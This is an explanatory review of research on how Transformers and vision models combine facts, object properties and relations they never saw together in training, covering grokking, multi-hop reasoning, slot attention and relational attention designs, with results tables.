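The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, which made 40,000 atomic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle". Joining two atomic facts gives an inferred fact, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model trained on all 40,000 atomic facts, but the inferred facts in training were built from only 95% of them. One test used new combinations of facts from that 95%. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used combinations of the remaining 5%, which the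 model had seen only singly.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted the training data but got at most 9.2% of the new in-distribution combinations right. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even after two million steps. Larger models and more data didn't change this.

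Wang and colleagues explain the late jump by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 inferred facts in training for each in-distribution atomic fact, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts. A model that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 atomic facts, or 80,000 in total. The model learns to memorise more quickly, but weight decay slowly pushes it towards the solution that stores less. Raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts sped up the jump, while adding data at the same ratio didn't.

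The second copy is also the reason for the OOD failure. Tracing how changes to the model's internal states affected its answers showed that the lower layers perform the first look-up and the upper layers perform the second. Suppose "Michelle was born in 1964" is one of the facts kept out of the training combinations. The lower layers store it because the model is trained on it directly. The upper layers store only facts that came second in some training combination, so they don't store Michelle's birth year. The model can identify Michelle in the first look-up but can't retrieve her birth year in the second.

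Comparison avoids this problem. In another experiment, models learned 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities and had to compare two entities, for example by saying which was younger. They also needed grokking, but here they succeeded on facts they had never seen combined in training. The two look-ups do not depend on each other, so the lower layers do both at once from a single copy of the facts, and the upper layers compare the results. Whether the same architecture generalises therefore depends on the kind of question, and a failure on composition is poor evidence of a failure on relations in general.

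Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the explanation by varying the two facts separately. The standard model eventually answered correctly when it had seen the first fact only on its own, but never when it had seen the second only on its own. They also found that the model already has the answer to a one-fact question by the fifth of its eight layers, so training on single facts teaches the layers above to pass the answer on but not to look up facts.

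Both studies tried the same remedy, which was to give the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The model then runs through one set of layers twice, and a fact stored for the first look-up is available for the second. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues this made OOD generalisation possible, though it came much more slowly than in-distribution generalisation. Zhang and colleagues reported these accuracies:

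| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, real facts in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Near perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seen only singly | Seen in combinations | Improves late in training | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only singly | Near chance | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance | 0.84 | 0.66 |

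Weight sharing had helped with chained list operations in work by Csordás and colleagues for a similar reason. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which also studied Transformers that share weights, warns against treating grokking as proof of step-by-step look-up, because a model can grok without forming the generalising pathway and can also form that pathway without grokking.

### Orderings in the weights and in the prompt

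Transformers can reverse facts given in the prompt but fail to reverse facts learned into the weights. With orderings, they can succeed on facts in the weights and fail on facts in the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* tested transitive inference, which means concluding that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. Small Transformers learned a ranking of seven images, A to G, from training questions about neighbouring images only.

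When the ranking stayed fixed throughout training, so that the model could store it in its weights, the model also correctly judged pairs of items that weren't neighbours. Like people and animals, it did better the further apart the items were. The failure on distant pairs, mentioned earlier with the family chains, occurred when every training sequence had a new ranking. The model then had to read the ranking from the prompt, and it learned to copy the label of the matching pair. Even then, it did better than chance on pairs that included the top or bottom item.

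The paper's explanation is that storing a ranking encourages a model to give each item a number, and the order of numbers is transitive. If A is 7, B is 6 and C is 5, the model compares A and C correctly without training on that pair. A model that copies a label from the prompt needs no such numbers. Pretraining the prompt-reading models on linear regression, which requires quantities on a scale, was enough to make them transitive, as was training them on distant pairs.

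The neighbouring pairs don't prove that A beats C, since rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper but rock doesn't beat paper. So the result concerns an inductive bias, and the model that copied labels made no logical mistake. Released language models showed a related effect when they could answer only yes or no. Six of the seven did better when told to picture the items on a number line than when told to picture a circle. The advantage was largest when the stated order contradicted common knowledge, such as a goldfish being bigger than a whale.

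### What worked examples and written steps can fix

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) asked whether a prompt can help a model join facts that never appeared together in training. Each fact set one letter's value to another's plus a small number, such as B = A + 1 or C = B + 2. Training sequences might contain A = 100 and B = 101, or B = 50 and C = 52, mixed with unrelated letters, but never the whole chain from A to C. In the test, the model had to write out complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

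Without an example in the prompt, the models almost never wrote the right letters in the right order, though they gave the right value for the next letter when the earlier part of the chain was already there. One worked example, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103, sharply raised the score for whole chains, but further examples either didn't help or lowered it. The models needed at least two layers with two attention heads each, and their training chains had to be at least about 0.3 times as long as the test chains, or three letters for a test chain of ten.

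The example shows the path, so the model only has to copy the order of the letters and work out each value. This does combine separate facts, but it doesn't show that the model could find the path by itself.

Writing out steps should also get around the missing second copy of the facts, because each step then needs only one fact, and the lower layers hold them all. Steps are less useful against the reversal curse. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can't write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" until it has retrieved the name Tom Cruise. It could go through famous actors and check each one's mother, but that works only if it can guess that the son is a famous actor.

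### Two-hop questions answered at once

Tests of released models have to rule out shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions where the subject and the answer might have occurred in the same training text.

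*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removed the problem more thoroughly by teaching invented facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. The study of grokked Transformers suggests this may be because a real fact has probably been the second fact in many combinations during pretraining, while a newly taught one has not.

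Ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably teach two-hop look-up, even when the prompt contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to give Bob's birth year immediately. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The best Transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models, without the further training that released systems get, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill.

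Much stronger models have since learned it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra follows chains of up to ten look-ups in a prompt without error and without visible steps. Combining facts stored in the weights is harder, but models have improved quickly at that too. On two-hop questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, GPT-4 got 9.7% right without written steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of three-hop questions right. Both Gemini scores came from prompts that included a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which gave the model extra tokens to compute on. Without the count, it got 46% on two hops and 18% on three.

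GPT-6 Astra can combine more facts. One set of questions concerns a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds one more look-up needed to identify the city. Each model had 20 or 50 attempts at each question and used no reasoning tokens.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
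|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, to find the national capital furthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| The city of Ulm, to find its longest river | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, to find his birth city | 20% | 0% |

Two-hop questions about well-known facts are therefore no longer a general weakness of Transformer-based systems, though accuracy still falls as chains get longer. These facts appear in many contexts in pretraining, so the scores don't show whether Astra could combine two newly taught facts, a task GPT-4o failed. Astra may lead because it runs some of its layers more than once, like the looped models of Zhang and colleagues. This is a guess, since the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka was still treating accounts of Astra's architecture as rumour in September 2026.

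## Unseen combinations of object properties in images

A model that answers questions about a picture must first identify the objects and each one's properties. If a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres gives a wrong answer about a blue cube, it may have misidentified the object or its properties, or it may have identified them correctly but failed to use the new combination. Researchers try to separate these causes with computer-generated images, in which they choose every object.

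### How slot attention finds objects

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual procedure for dividing an image into objects. It takes an ordinary vision network's feature vectors, one for each patch of the image, and produces a much smaller set of slots.

The slots start as random vectors, all drawn from the same distribution. No slot is therefore reserved for one type of object or one part of the image, and the number of slots can change after training. In each round, the model computes a query from every slot, and a key and a value from every image feature. The score M_ij is the dot product of key i and query j, scaled as in ordinary attention. The softmax then runs over the slots:

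$$\mathrm{attn}_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{M_{il}}}$$

In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to one, so two queries can both concentrate on the same token. In slot attention, the weights that one image feature gives to all the slots add up to one. If one slot takes more of a feature, less remains for the others, which is why researchers say that slots compete. Each slot then takes an average of the feature values, weighted by its shares:

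$$u_j=\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{attn}_{ij}}{\sum_l \mathrm{attn}_{lj}}\,v_i$$

Suppose that a red cube covers two patches, a blue sphere covers one, and there are two slots.

| Patch | Score, slot 1 | Score, slot 2 | Share, slot 1 | Share, slot 2 | Weight in slot 1's average | Weight in slot 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, left half | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Cube, right half | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
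| Sphere | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Slot 1 gets 93% of its new content from the cube, and slot 2 gets 69% from the sphere. A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, combines this new content with what each slot held before. Each slot now resembles one object more closely, so its query tends to match that object's patches better in the next round. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. In the first, a slot could still mix parts of several objects, but by the second the slots had begun to specialise in single ones.

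The slot model can learn to separate objects without labels. A decoder draws a partial picture from each slot and combines them, and training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original image. On scenes of up to six simple 3D objects, the resulting outlines scored 98.8 for agreement with the true ones, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A version that replaced slot attention with a fully connected network scored 60.4. With 11 slots, the slot model also separated objects well in scenes of up to ten objects.

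### What one vector per object should do

With a dense representation, a model has to work out which patches belong to the same object each time it answers a question. If it groups them wrongly, it can assign one object's colour to another, an error that released vision-language models also make. If each slot holds one object, the colour and shape in a slot belong to the same object. The slots also share one format, because the same weights update them all. A network that has learned to read "blue" from a slot holding a sphere might therefore also read it from a slot holding a cube.

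A model that uses slot attention can generalise from blue spheres and red cubes to blue cubes only if blue affects a slot's vector in much the same way whatever the object's shape. Slot attention doesn't guarantee this, because each slot is a single vector, and the vector for a blue cube could be unlike those for blue spheres and red cubes. Slots therefore give good reason to expect success on new scenes made of familiar objects, but less reason to expect it on new objects that combine familiar properties.

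In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) trained 250 models on five sets of simple scenes and found a similar division. Four kinds of model, including slot attention, separated scenes into objects, and two others compressed the whole image into one vector. They then gave one object in each test scene an unfamiliar colour or shape, or a texture from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, and used a small network to predict every object's properties from the models' representations.

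For the object-centric models, the small network predicted the unchanged objects' properties about as well as before, but it often did significantly worse on the altered object. Retraining it on altered scenes brought little improvement, which suggests that the altered object's vector represented it poorly. Cropping the image often made it harder for the models to separate the objects, while covering part of the scene with a grey square usually had little effect. These tests used new colours and shapes, so they don't show how the models would handle new combinations of familiar ones.

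### Three rendered worlds

In a 2026 ICML paper, Kapl and colleagues tested new combinations of object properties. They rendered scenes in the style of three existing data sets. CLEVRTex has 192 possible objects, made from 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials. Super-CLEVR has 21 kinds of vehicle that vary in size, material, colour and texture. MOVi-C has 36 everyday items, such as shoes and toasters, in 3 sizes.

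In each world, the researchers held out 20% of the possible objects for the test. The easy training set used 80% of all possible objects, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. Super-CLEVR has so many combinations that, with these percentages, the test was no harder than ordinary test data, so its training sets used 10%, 5% and 1% instead. All the training sets were the same size, with 40,000 images of three to six objects each and about 42 questions per image.

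The dense representations came from DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two widely used pretrained vision models. For each one, Kapl and colleagues trained a slot attention model to reconstruct the dense features from seven slots. A small Transformer with either two or five layers then read the question and the image vectors and chose an answer.

Each training step of the answering model needed about four times as much computation with DINOv2's 256 vectors as with seven slots. The researchers therefore compared the models at equal computation as well as at the end of training. They also added a layer that reduced DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven or expanded the seven slots to 256 vectors.

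The table gives DINOv2's accuracy on the held-out objects and how many points better or worse its slot version did. The last column is for a five-layer model that received the true properties of every object instead of an image.

| Training set | Dense, 2 layers | Slots' difference | Dense, 5 layers | Slots' difference | True properties, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 | 99.2% |
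| CLEVRTex medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 | 97.5% |
| CLEVRTex hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 | 93.3% |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 | 91.6% |
| Super-CLEVR hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 | 96.3% |
| MOVi-C medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 | 84.2% |
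| MOVi-C hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 | 78.8% |

Slots did better than dense features on eight of the nine sets with the small answering model, but on only three with the larger one, where dense features led on most of the easier sets. A model that saw only the questions scored 41% to 49%. On MOVi-C, every model that read images scored close to that, so a one-point difference there means little. Slots have a clear advantage only on CLEVRTex.

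The gains don't come just from having fewer vectors. On medium CLEVRTex with the small answering model, reducing DINOv2's output to seven vectors with the extra layer lowered its score by 4.8 points, and grouping the patches into seven clusters lowered it by 9.1. Seven was also a slightly poor choice for the number of slots. With 11 slots, the larger answering model scored 85.7% on easy CLEVRTex, eliminating the dense features' 2.9-point lead.

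Dense features needed more computation than slots to score higher. On easy Super-CLEVR, they needed 1.5 times as much to match the slots' best score, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. This count covers only the answering model, not the 300,000 steps used to train each slot model on images from the same rendered worlds. DINOv2 was not trained on those images, so part of the slots' advantage may come from the slot models' training on them.

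Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help most when data, variety or computation is limited. Even with slots, the larger answering model did worse on new objects in hard CLEVRTex, scoring 55.5% compared with 90.2% on familiar ones.

### Why true properties are not enough

On hard CLEVRTex, the model that received the true properties scored 99.6% on familiar objects and 76.2% on new ones. With the easy training set, it scored 99.2% on the same test.

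The hard set contains about 38 of the 192 possible objects. Each shape could come in 24 combinations of size and material, but the training images show about five of them. There are 64 possible pairs of shape and material, so at least 26 never appear. When asked what the teapot is made of, a model using the general method would find the object whose shape is "teapot" and copy its material. With so few objects, the model can instead learn to recognise each one as a whole and still answer every training question correctly. This shortcut fails when the teapot is made of a material that no training teapot had.

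This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Kapl and colleagues didn't look inside the answering model. It fits the fact that accuracy on familiar objects usually rose as variety fell, since fewer objects are easier to memorise. Vision also matters, because models that read images scored about 20 points lower on the hard set than the model given the true properties.

### More images or more variety

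Kapl and colleagues also varied the number of training images. Nearly all models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set, so the variety of the images mattered more than their number.

Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh studied unseen combinations of properties in single objects in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They picked two properties, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, and trained models on only k combinations for each value. With n = 4 and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. Most of their experiments trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch. A vision Transformer did no better, so the results don't point to a weakness specific to Transformers.

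With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the six combinations they had seen. On the three unseen combinations, digit recognition fell by about 78% in a data set of coloured digits. But in every data set, recognition of at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%, so the networks usually learned one of the two properties well and confused the other.

The researchers then used up to four times as many training images, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60% to 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that variety matters more than quantity, because the experiment used k = 1. Each colour therefore always came with the same shape, and no number of such images could have ruled out a shortcut. Kapl and colleagues' comparison of 16,384 images with 40,000 is better evidence, because the properties in their images were less strictly tied together.

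Uselis and colleagues found that models did much better on new combinations of object properties when training covered more of the possible combinations. When training covered less than about 10% of them, accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. With coverage between 25% and 75%, accuracy reached 60% to 80%, and above 75% coverage it was over 90% on most of the data sets.

The networks' internal representations also changed as variety increased. At moderate variety, a simple classifier trained on all combinations could read both properties from the representations, but the network's own classifier still made mistakes on new combinations. At high variety, the representations became nearly additive, meaning that the vector for a red cube was close to a "red" vector plus a "cube" vector. Three familiar combinations then determine a fourth, as they did when each colour and shape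 had a hidden number. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. The combinations must also link up, as in Wiedemer and colleagues' condition of connected support. The proof doesn't show how to get an additive representation from limited data.

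Large pretrained models partly represent an image as a sum of vectors, one for each property value, such as the colour red. Researchers estimated these vectors from two combinations per value for several models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. In every data set, the best model recognised at least one property in new combinations with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect on all the data sets. Web-scale training data may not supply the missing combinations, since most pairs of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

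### One layer that handles new combinations

In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a very small Transformer, with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network, to find the object that a command such as "red cylinder" describes on a 6-by-6 grid. They left some combinations out of the training data, such as green squares as targets. The model scored 100% on the held-out cases, although for one group the researchers first had to change the training data. It also scored 100% when the command included a relative size, such as "small red cylinder".

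The network is small enough for the researchers to explain its whole computation. Each cell i of the grid gets a score of approximately

$$L_i\approx 2+\sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{ij}s_j$$

where C is the set of command words, α_ij is the attention that the cell gives to word j, and s_j is a number that depends on the word. The attention is high when the word matches the cell's contents. Suppose that each match adds 1 and a mismatch adds nothing. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder scores 4, a blue cylinder and a red circle score 3 each, and a green square scores 2. The contribution of "red" is separate from that of "cylinder", so it makes no difference whether the two ever occurred together in training.

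Following a command that relates two objects, such as a request for an object of the same colour as another, involves finding one object and then the other. In one test, a model with one layer scored 31.9% on such commands, and a model with two layers scored 99.4%.

The grid gave the network an important advantage, because each cell's input already listed colour, shape and size separately, whereas a vision model has to extract these properties from pixels. The held-out combinations were also few, and most pairs of colour and shape still appeared in training. Kapl and colleagues' model with true properties was nearly perfect on the easy sets, where conditions were similar, and failed only when most combinations were missing.

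Sikarwar and colleagues also tested larger Transformers on ReaSCAN, an existing data set in which an agent follows longer commands on a grid. Their best version averaged 82.2% on the held-out tests, against 69.9% for an earlier Transformer. The input format caused part of the earlier failure. When a second object stood in the corner of a box, the data set added the two objects' vectors together to describe that cell, which made it impossible to tell which colour or size belonged to which object. Giving the box its own part of the vector raised accuracy on the most affected test from 72.7% to 86.0%.

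Another ReaSCAN test used chains of clauses joined by "that is", as in a square that is in the same row as a cylinder that is in the same column as a circle. The test was unfair because the training data gave no way to tell this structure from clauses joined by "and", and the model scored 27.3%. After the researchers added such chains to the training data, their best model scored 85.6% on chains one step longer.

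*On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning* (2024) compared several kinds of network on questions that combine different types of input. It tested whether they could ignore distracting items, handle new combinations of tasks, and solve tasks with more steps than in training. The ICLR 2024 conference abstract reports that recurrent networks and standard Transformers did poorly on most tests, that networks with cross-attention, in which one type of input attends directly to the other, did better, and that every architecture failed on the tasks with more steps. A revised abstract attributes the better results equally to cross-attention and to having more attention layers, so the standard Transformer's poor result may partly reflect a lack of depth.

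### New combinations of operations on objects

A model can also learn every object and operation and still fail to combine the operations. *COGITAO* tests this with coloured shapes on a grid. A program selects from 28 transformations, such as moving a shape up by one cell, rotating it or changing its colour. A sequence of tokens specifies which transformations to apply and in what order, and the model has to produce the whole output grid.

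The researchers trained four kinds of Transformer, each with about a million parameters, on 100,000 examples per experiment. One was a looped Transformer that sets its own number of passes. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if every one of its cells is right.

| Training | Test | Looped Transformer, familiar | Looped Transformer, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations and some pairs | Unseen pairs | 81.0% | 0.1% |
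| Some pairs only | Unseen pairs | 79.0% | 0.1% |
| Single transformations and some pairs | Sequences of three | 82.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 or 2 objects | 3 or 4 objects | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| Objects up to 5×5 | Objects from 6×6 to 10×10 | 92.0% | 27.2% |
| Symmetric, one colour | Asymmetric, several colours | 86.8% | 37.5% |

The other three Transformers scored 0.0% on unseen pairs. Extra objects were much less of a problem, perhaps because the model can apply the same operation to each object separately. On unseen pairs, the models sometimes applied a transformation from training instead of the requested one, such as moving a shape right when the tokens specified up. Neither more training examples nor more training steps improved generalisation.

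Reusing layers helped with chained look-ups and list operations but made almost no difference here, possibly because a model trained on whole pairs can learn each pair as a single operation without learning to split it into its parts. Including single transformations in the training set should have made this less likely, but the score on unseen pairs was the same with and without them.

The researchers also tried similar tasks on released language models, with five worked examples in each prompt and 50 prompts per test. When the prompt named the transformations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems with a pair that the examples had shown, and 14 of 50 with a new pair. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4. When codes replaced the names, Gemini solved 28 problems with familiar pairs and 18 with new ones, so having the names didn't help it to combine the transformations. Nobody outside the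 companies knows how much these models had been trained on similar grids. Five examples may also not show clearly what each transformation does, so some wrong answers may come from uncertainty about the individual transformations rather than a failure to combine them.

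## Visual relations among shapes never seen in training

Two shapes can be the same whatever they look like. A model that has learned "same" from stars and moons should recognise that two identical squiggles are the same, even if it never saw a squiggle in training. The blue cubes combined a familiar colour and shape, but here the shapes themselves are new and only the rule is familiar.

### Pairs, and pairs of pairs

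Psychologists devised these tests for animals and children. In 1983 David Premack sorted them into three kinds. In match-to-sample, a picture shows one shape at the top and two below, and the task is to choose the lower shape that matches the top one. With a star at the top, a star at the bottom left and a cross at the bottom right, the answer is "left". In same-different, the picture shows two shapes, and the answer for two stars is "same". Relational match-to-sample replaces each of the three shapes in match-to-sample with a pair. If the top pair is two stars, the correct lower pair is two circles rather than a moon and a cross, although neither lower pair contains a star.

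A general sense of similarity is enough for match-to-sample, but relational match-to-sample requires judging each pair and then comparing those judgements. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) reviews research showing that match-to-sample is the easiest of the three tests and relational match-to-sample the hardest, both for other species and for children. Puebla and Bowers also devised an intermediate test, second-order same-different, in which the task is to decide whether two pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two stars above two circles, and also for a star and a moon above a circle and a cross.

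The Abstract Reasoning Tasks (ART) data set adds two puzzles with rows of three shapes. In "identity rules", if the top row is star, moon, star and the bottom row starts with circle, cross, the missing shape is a circle. In "distribution of three", both rows contain the same three shapes in any order, and the model picks the missing one from four choices. ART draws its shapes from 100 text characters. In its hardest version, the training puzzles use only 5 of them and the test puzzles use the other 95.

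### Grids and matrix puzzles

The relational games are yes-or-no questions about shapes in a 3-by-3 grid. The training shapes are pentominoes, which consist of five joined squares. Some test grids contain hexominoes, which have six squares and look similar to pentominoes, while others contain striped patterns, which look different. In the hardest game, "match pattern", the top and bottom rows each hold three shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB.

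Matrix puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a long-established intelligence test. The solver sees a 3-by-3 grid of panels with the last one missing and chooses the missing panel from eight candidates. For example, if the number of dots rises by one from left to right in every row, and the first two panels of the bottom row have three and four dots, the answer is the panel with five. The two best-known computer versions are PGM and RAVEN. PGM puzzles can combine several rules and more than 100 objects.

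In the first version of RAVEN, each wrong answer differed from the right one in a single property. Suppose the right answer is a small black triangle and the wrong ones are a small black square, a large black triangle and a small white triangle. A solver can find the right answer without looking at the puzzle by picking the most common shape, size and colour. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) report that Hu and colleagues showed this problem in 2021 with a model that received only the answer panels and came close to the best scores of the time. Hu and colleagues then built I-RAVEN, which balances the properties across the eight candidates so that this method no longer works.

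High scores on RAVEN before that correction are therefore weak evidence of reasoning. The problem on PGM is different. Models that score near the maximum on its ordinary puzzles fall close to chance when the test extends a property beyond its training range or applies rules to a property that had none in training.

### Relations mixed with features

Attention already compares objects, which is why it succeeds on template tasks. The leading explanation for poor results on new shapes is that attention doesn't keep the comparison separate from the objects compared. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, call its output "entangled", and their remedy changes one part of the formula:

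$$\text{ordinary: } o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j\qquad\qquad \text{Abstractor: } A_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j$$

Both formulas compute the weights α_ij from the objects, but the Abstractor replaces the values v_j with learned vectors called symbols. A symbol s_j identifies an object, in the simplest version by its position in the sequence, but contains no information about what the object looks like.

If identical shapes get a relevance score of 1 and different shapes a score of 0, the attention weights for the last star in a row of star, moon, star are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Ordinary attention gives it a blend of 84% star and 16% moon. In a row of circle, cross, circle, the weights are the same, but the blend is 84% circle and 16% cross. If circles and crosses are new, the later layers receive a vector unlike any in training, although the pattern is still ABA. The Abstractor's output is 0.42 s₁ +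 0.16 s₂ + 0.42 s₃ for both rows.

The Abstractor's approach works only if its similarity scores carry over to the new shapes. If the network's vectors for a circle and a cross are almost alike, the pair gets a high score, and a row containing both looks like a row of identical shapes (AAA). The Abstractor therefore relies on the step that turns pictures into vectors, rather than on the later layers, to generalise.

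The experiments with the Abstractor mostly measured speed of learning. In one, models sorted sequences of 10 objects drawn from a fixed set of 48. With up to 3,000 training sequences, the Abstractor learned from far fewer examples than a standard Transformer of similar size. It also beat an otherwise identical model that used ordinary attention, which is good evidence that the change in attention caused the gain. But the 48 objects were the same in training and testing, so the experiment did not test generalisation to new ones.

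### What the relational games show

In *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) trained several networks on pentominoes and tested them on new shapes. Most received the nine grid cells as separate small images, so they didn't have to find the objects, but a plain convolutional network received the whole picture. Altabaa and Lafferty's own network computes dot products between all the objects, then compares the results for each group of three with learned templates, so one template might respond to any AAB group. CoRelNet, an earlier design, passes on only the similarities between objects. The table gives accuracy on the new shapes, hexominoes and stripes.

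| Game | Transformer, one layer | CoRelNet | Relational convolution | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two shapes the same? | 99.7 / 99.3% | 98.8 / 72.4% | 98.9 / 97.4% | 99.0 / 97.6% |
| Are the outer two of three the same? | 98.6 / 96.1% | 99.5 / 58.2% | 99.1 / 98.8% | 99.0 / 97.1% |
| Does the top shape occur in the bottom row? | 88.1 / 72.4% | 99.2 / 51.8% | 98.0 / 88.0% | 98.4 / 95.3% |
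| Does it occur there exactly once? | 86.7 / 75.3% | 98.0 / 60.6% | 96.7 / 94.6% | 59.7 / 59.0% |
| Do the rows match in pattern? | 62.7 / 59.1% | 94.2 / 58.1% | 96.1 / 87.0% | 49.9 / 48.9% |

The Transformer had the best score on the plain same-different game, even with stripes, so new shapes alone don't make ordinary attention fail. It did worse when it had to combine several comparisons. But it had only one layer, and matching patterns requires comparing the results of comparisons, which is difficult in one round of attention. Its 59% on the pattern-matching game may therefore reflect a lack of depth as much as a lack of relational structure.

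CoRelNet did not handle all new shapes well, even though a network that keeps only similarities should be the least sensitive to them. It was nearly perfect on hexominoes but scored between 52% and 72% on stripes. This is probably because training on pentominoes taught its image encoder to tell pentominoes apart, and the resulting vectors didn't separate striped patterns in the same way. The original CoRelNet also rescaled the objects' vectors in each image, but Altabaa and Lafferty left this step out because it would have confounded the comparison.

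A year later Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, proposed the Dual Attention Transformer. About half of its attention heads are ordinary, and the rest are relational heads that compute

$$a_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,(r_{ij}W_r+s_jW_s)$$

where r_ij is a list of dot products between different learned projections of objects i and j, and W_r and W_s are learned matrices. One entry might compare colours and another might compare shapes. In the Abstractor the weights α_ij have to carry the relation themselves, and the softmax can erase it. If it runs over three other objects, scores of 5, 5, 5 and scores of 0, 0, 0 both become three weights of one third, so an object that matches all three looks the same as one that matches none. Putting r_ij into the sum avoids this.

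Altabaa and Lafferty compared this model with standard two-layer Transformers on the relational games, using 250 to 2,500 training images for the easier games and 5,000 to 25,000 for match pattern. The new model needed fewer images to learn every game, with the largest gap on match pattern. Since the baseline now had two layers, depth can't explain the whole advantage. However, the test images were like the training ones, so these results don't show whether the advantage extends to hexominoes and stripes.

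### Finding the shapes in the picture first

The relational designs so far receive each object separately. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, start from the whole picture. Their model, OCRA, uses slot attention to separate the objects and gives each one a feature vector z and a position vector m. It then builds a vector for every pair of objects k and k′:

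$$r_{kk'}=(z_kW_z\cdot z_{k'}W_z)\,W_r+m_kW_m+m_{k'}W_m$$

The dot product is a single number, and it is the only information the rest of the network receives about how the two shapes look. The position vectors identify which pair the number belongs to. A Transformer then finds patterns among the pair vectors. Webb and colleagues had already trained the slot attention to reconstruct pictures of randomly placed objects, none of which were test shapes.

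The closest comparison is with a standard Transformer that directly reads the slots produced by the same pretrained slot attention. The scores are for ART puzzles made entirely of characters not seen in training.

| Puzzle | Transformer on slots, 15 training shapes | Transformer on slots, 5 shapes | OCRA, 15 shapes | OCRA, 5 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 87.5% | 68.5% | 96.5% | 88.0% |
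| Relational match-to-sample | 96.8% | 74.0% | 94.4% | 85.3% |
| Distribution of three | 95.8% | 60.6% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Identity rules | 97.2% | 78.3% | 96.7% | 92.8% |

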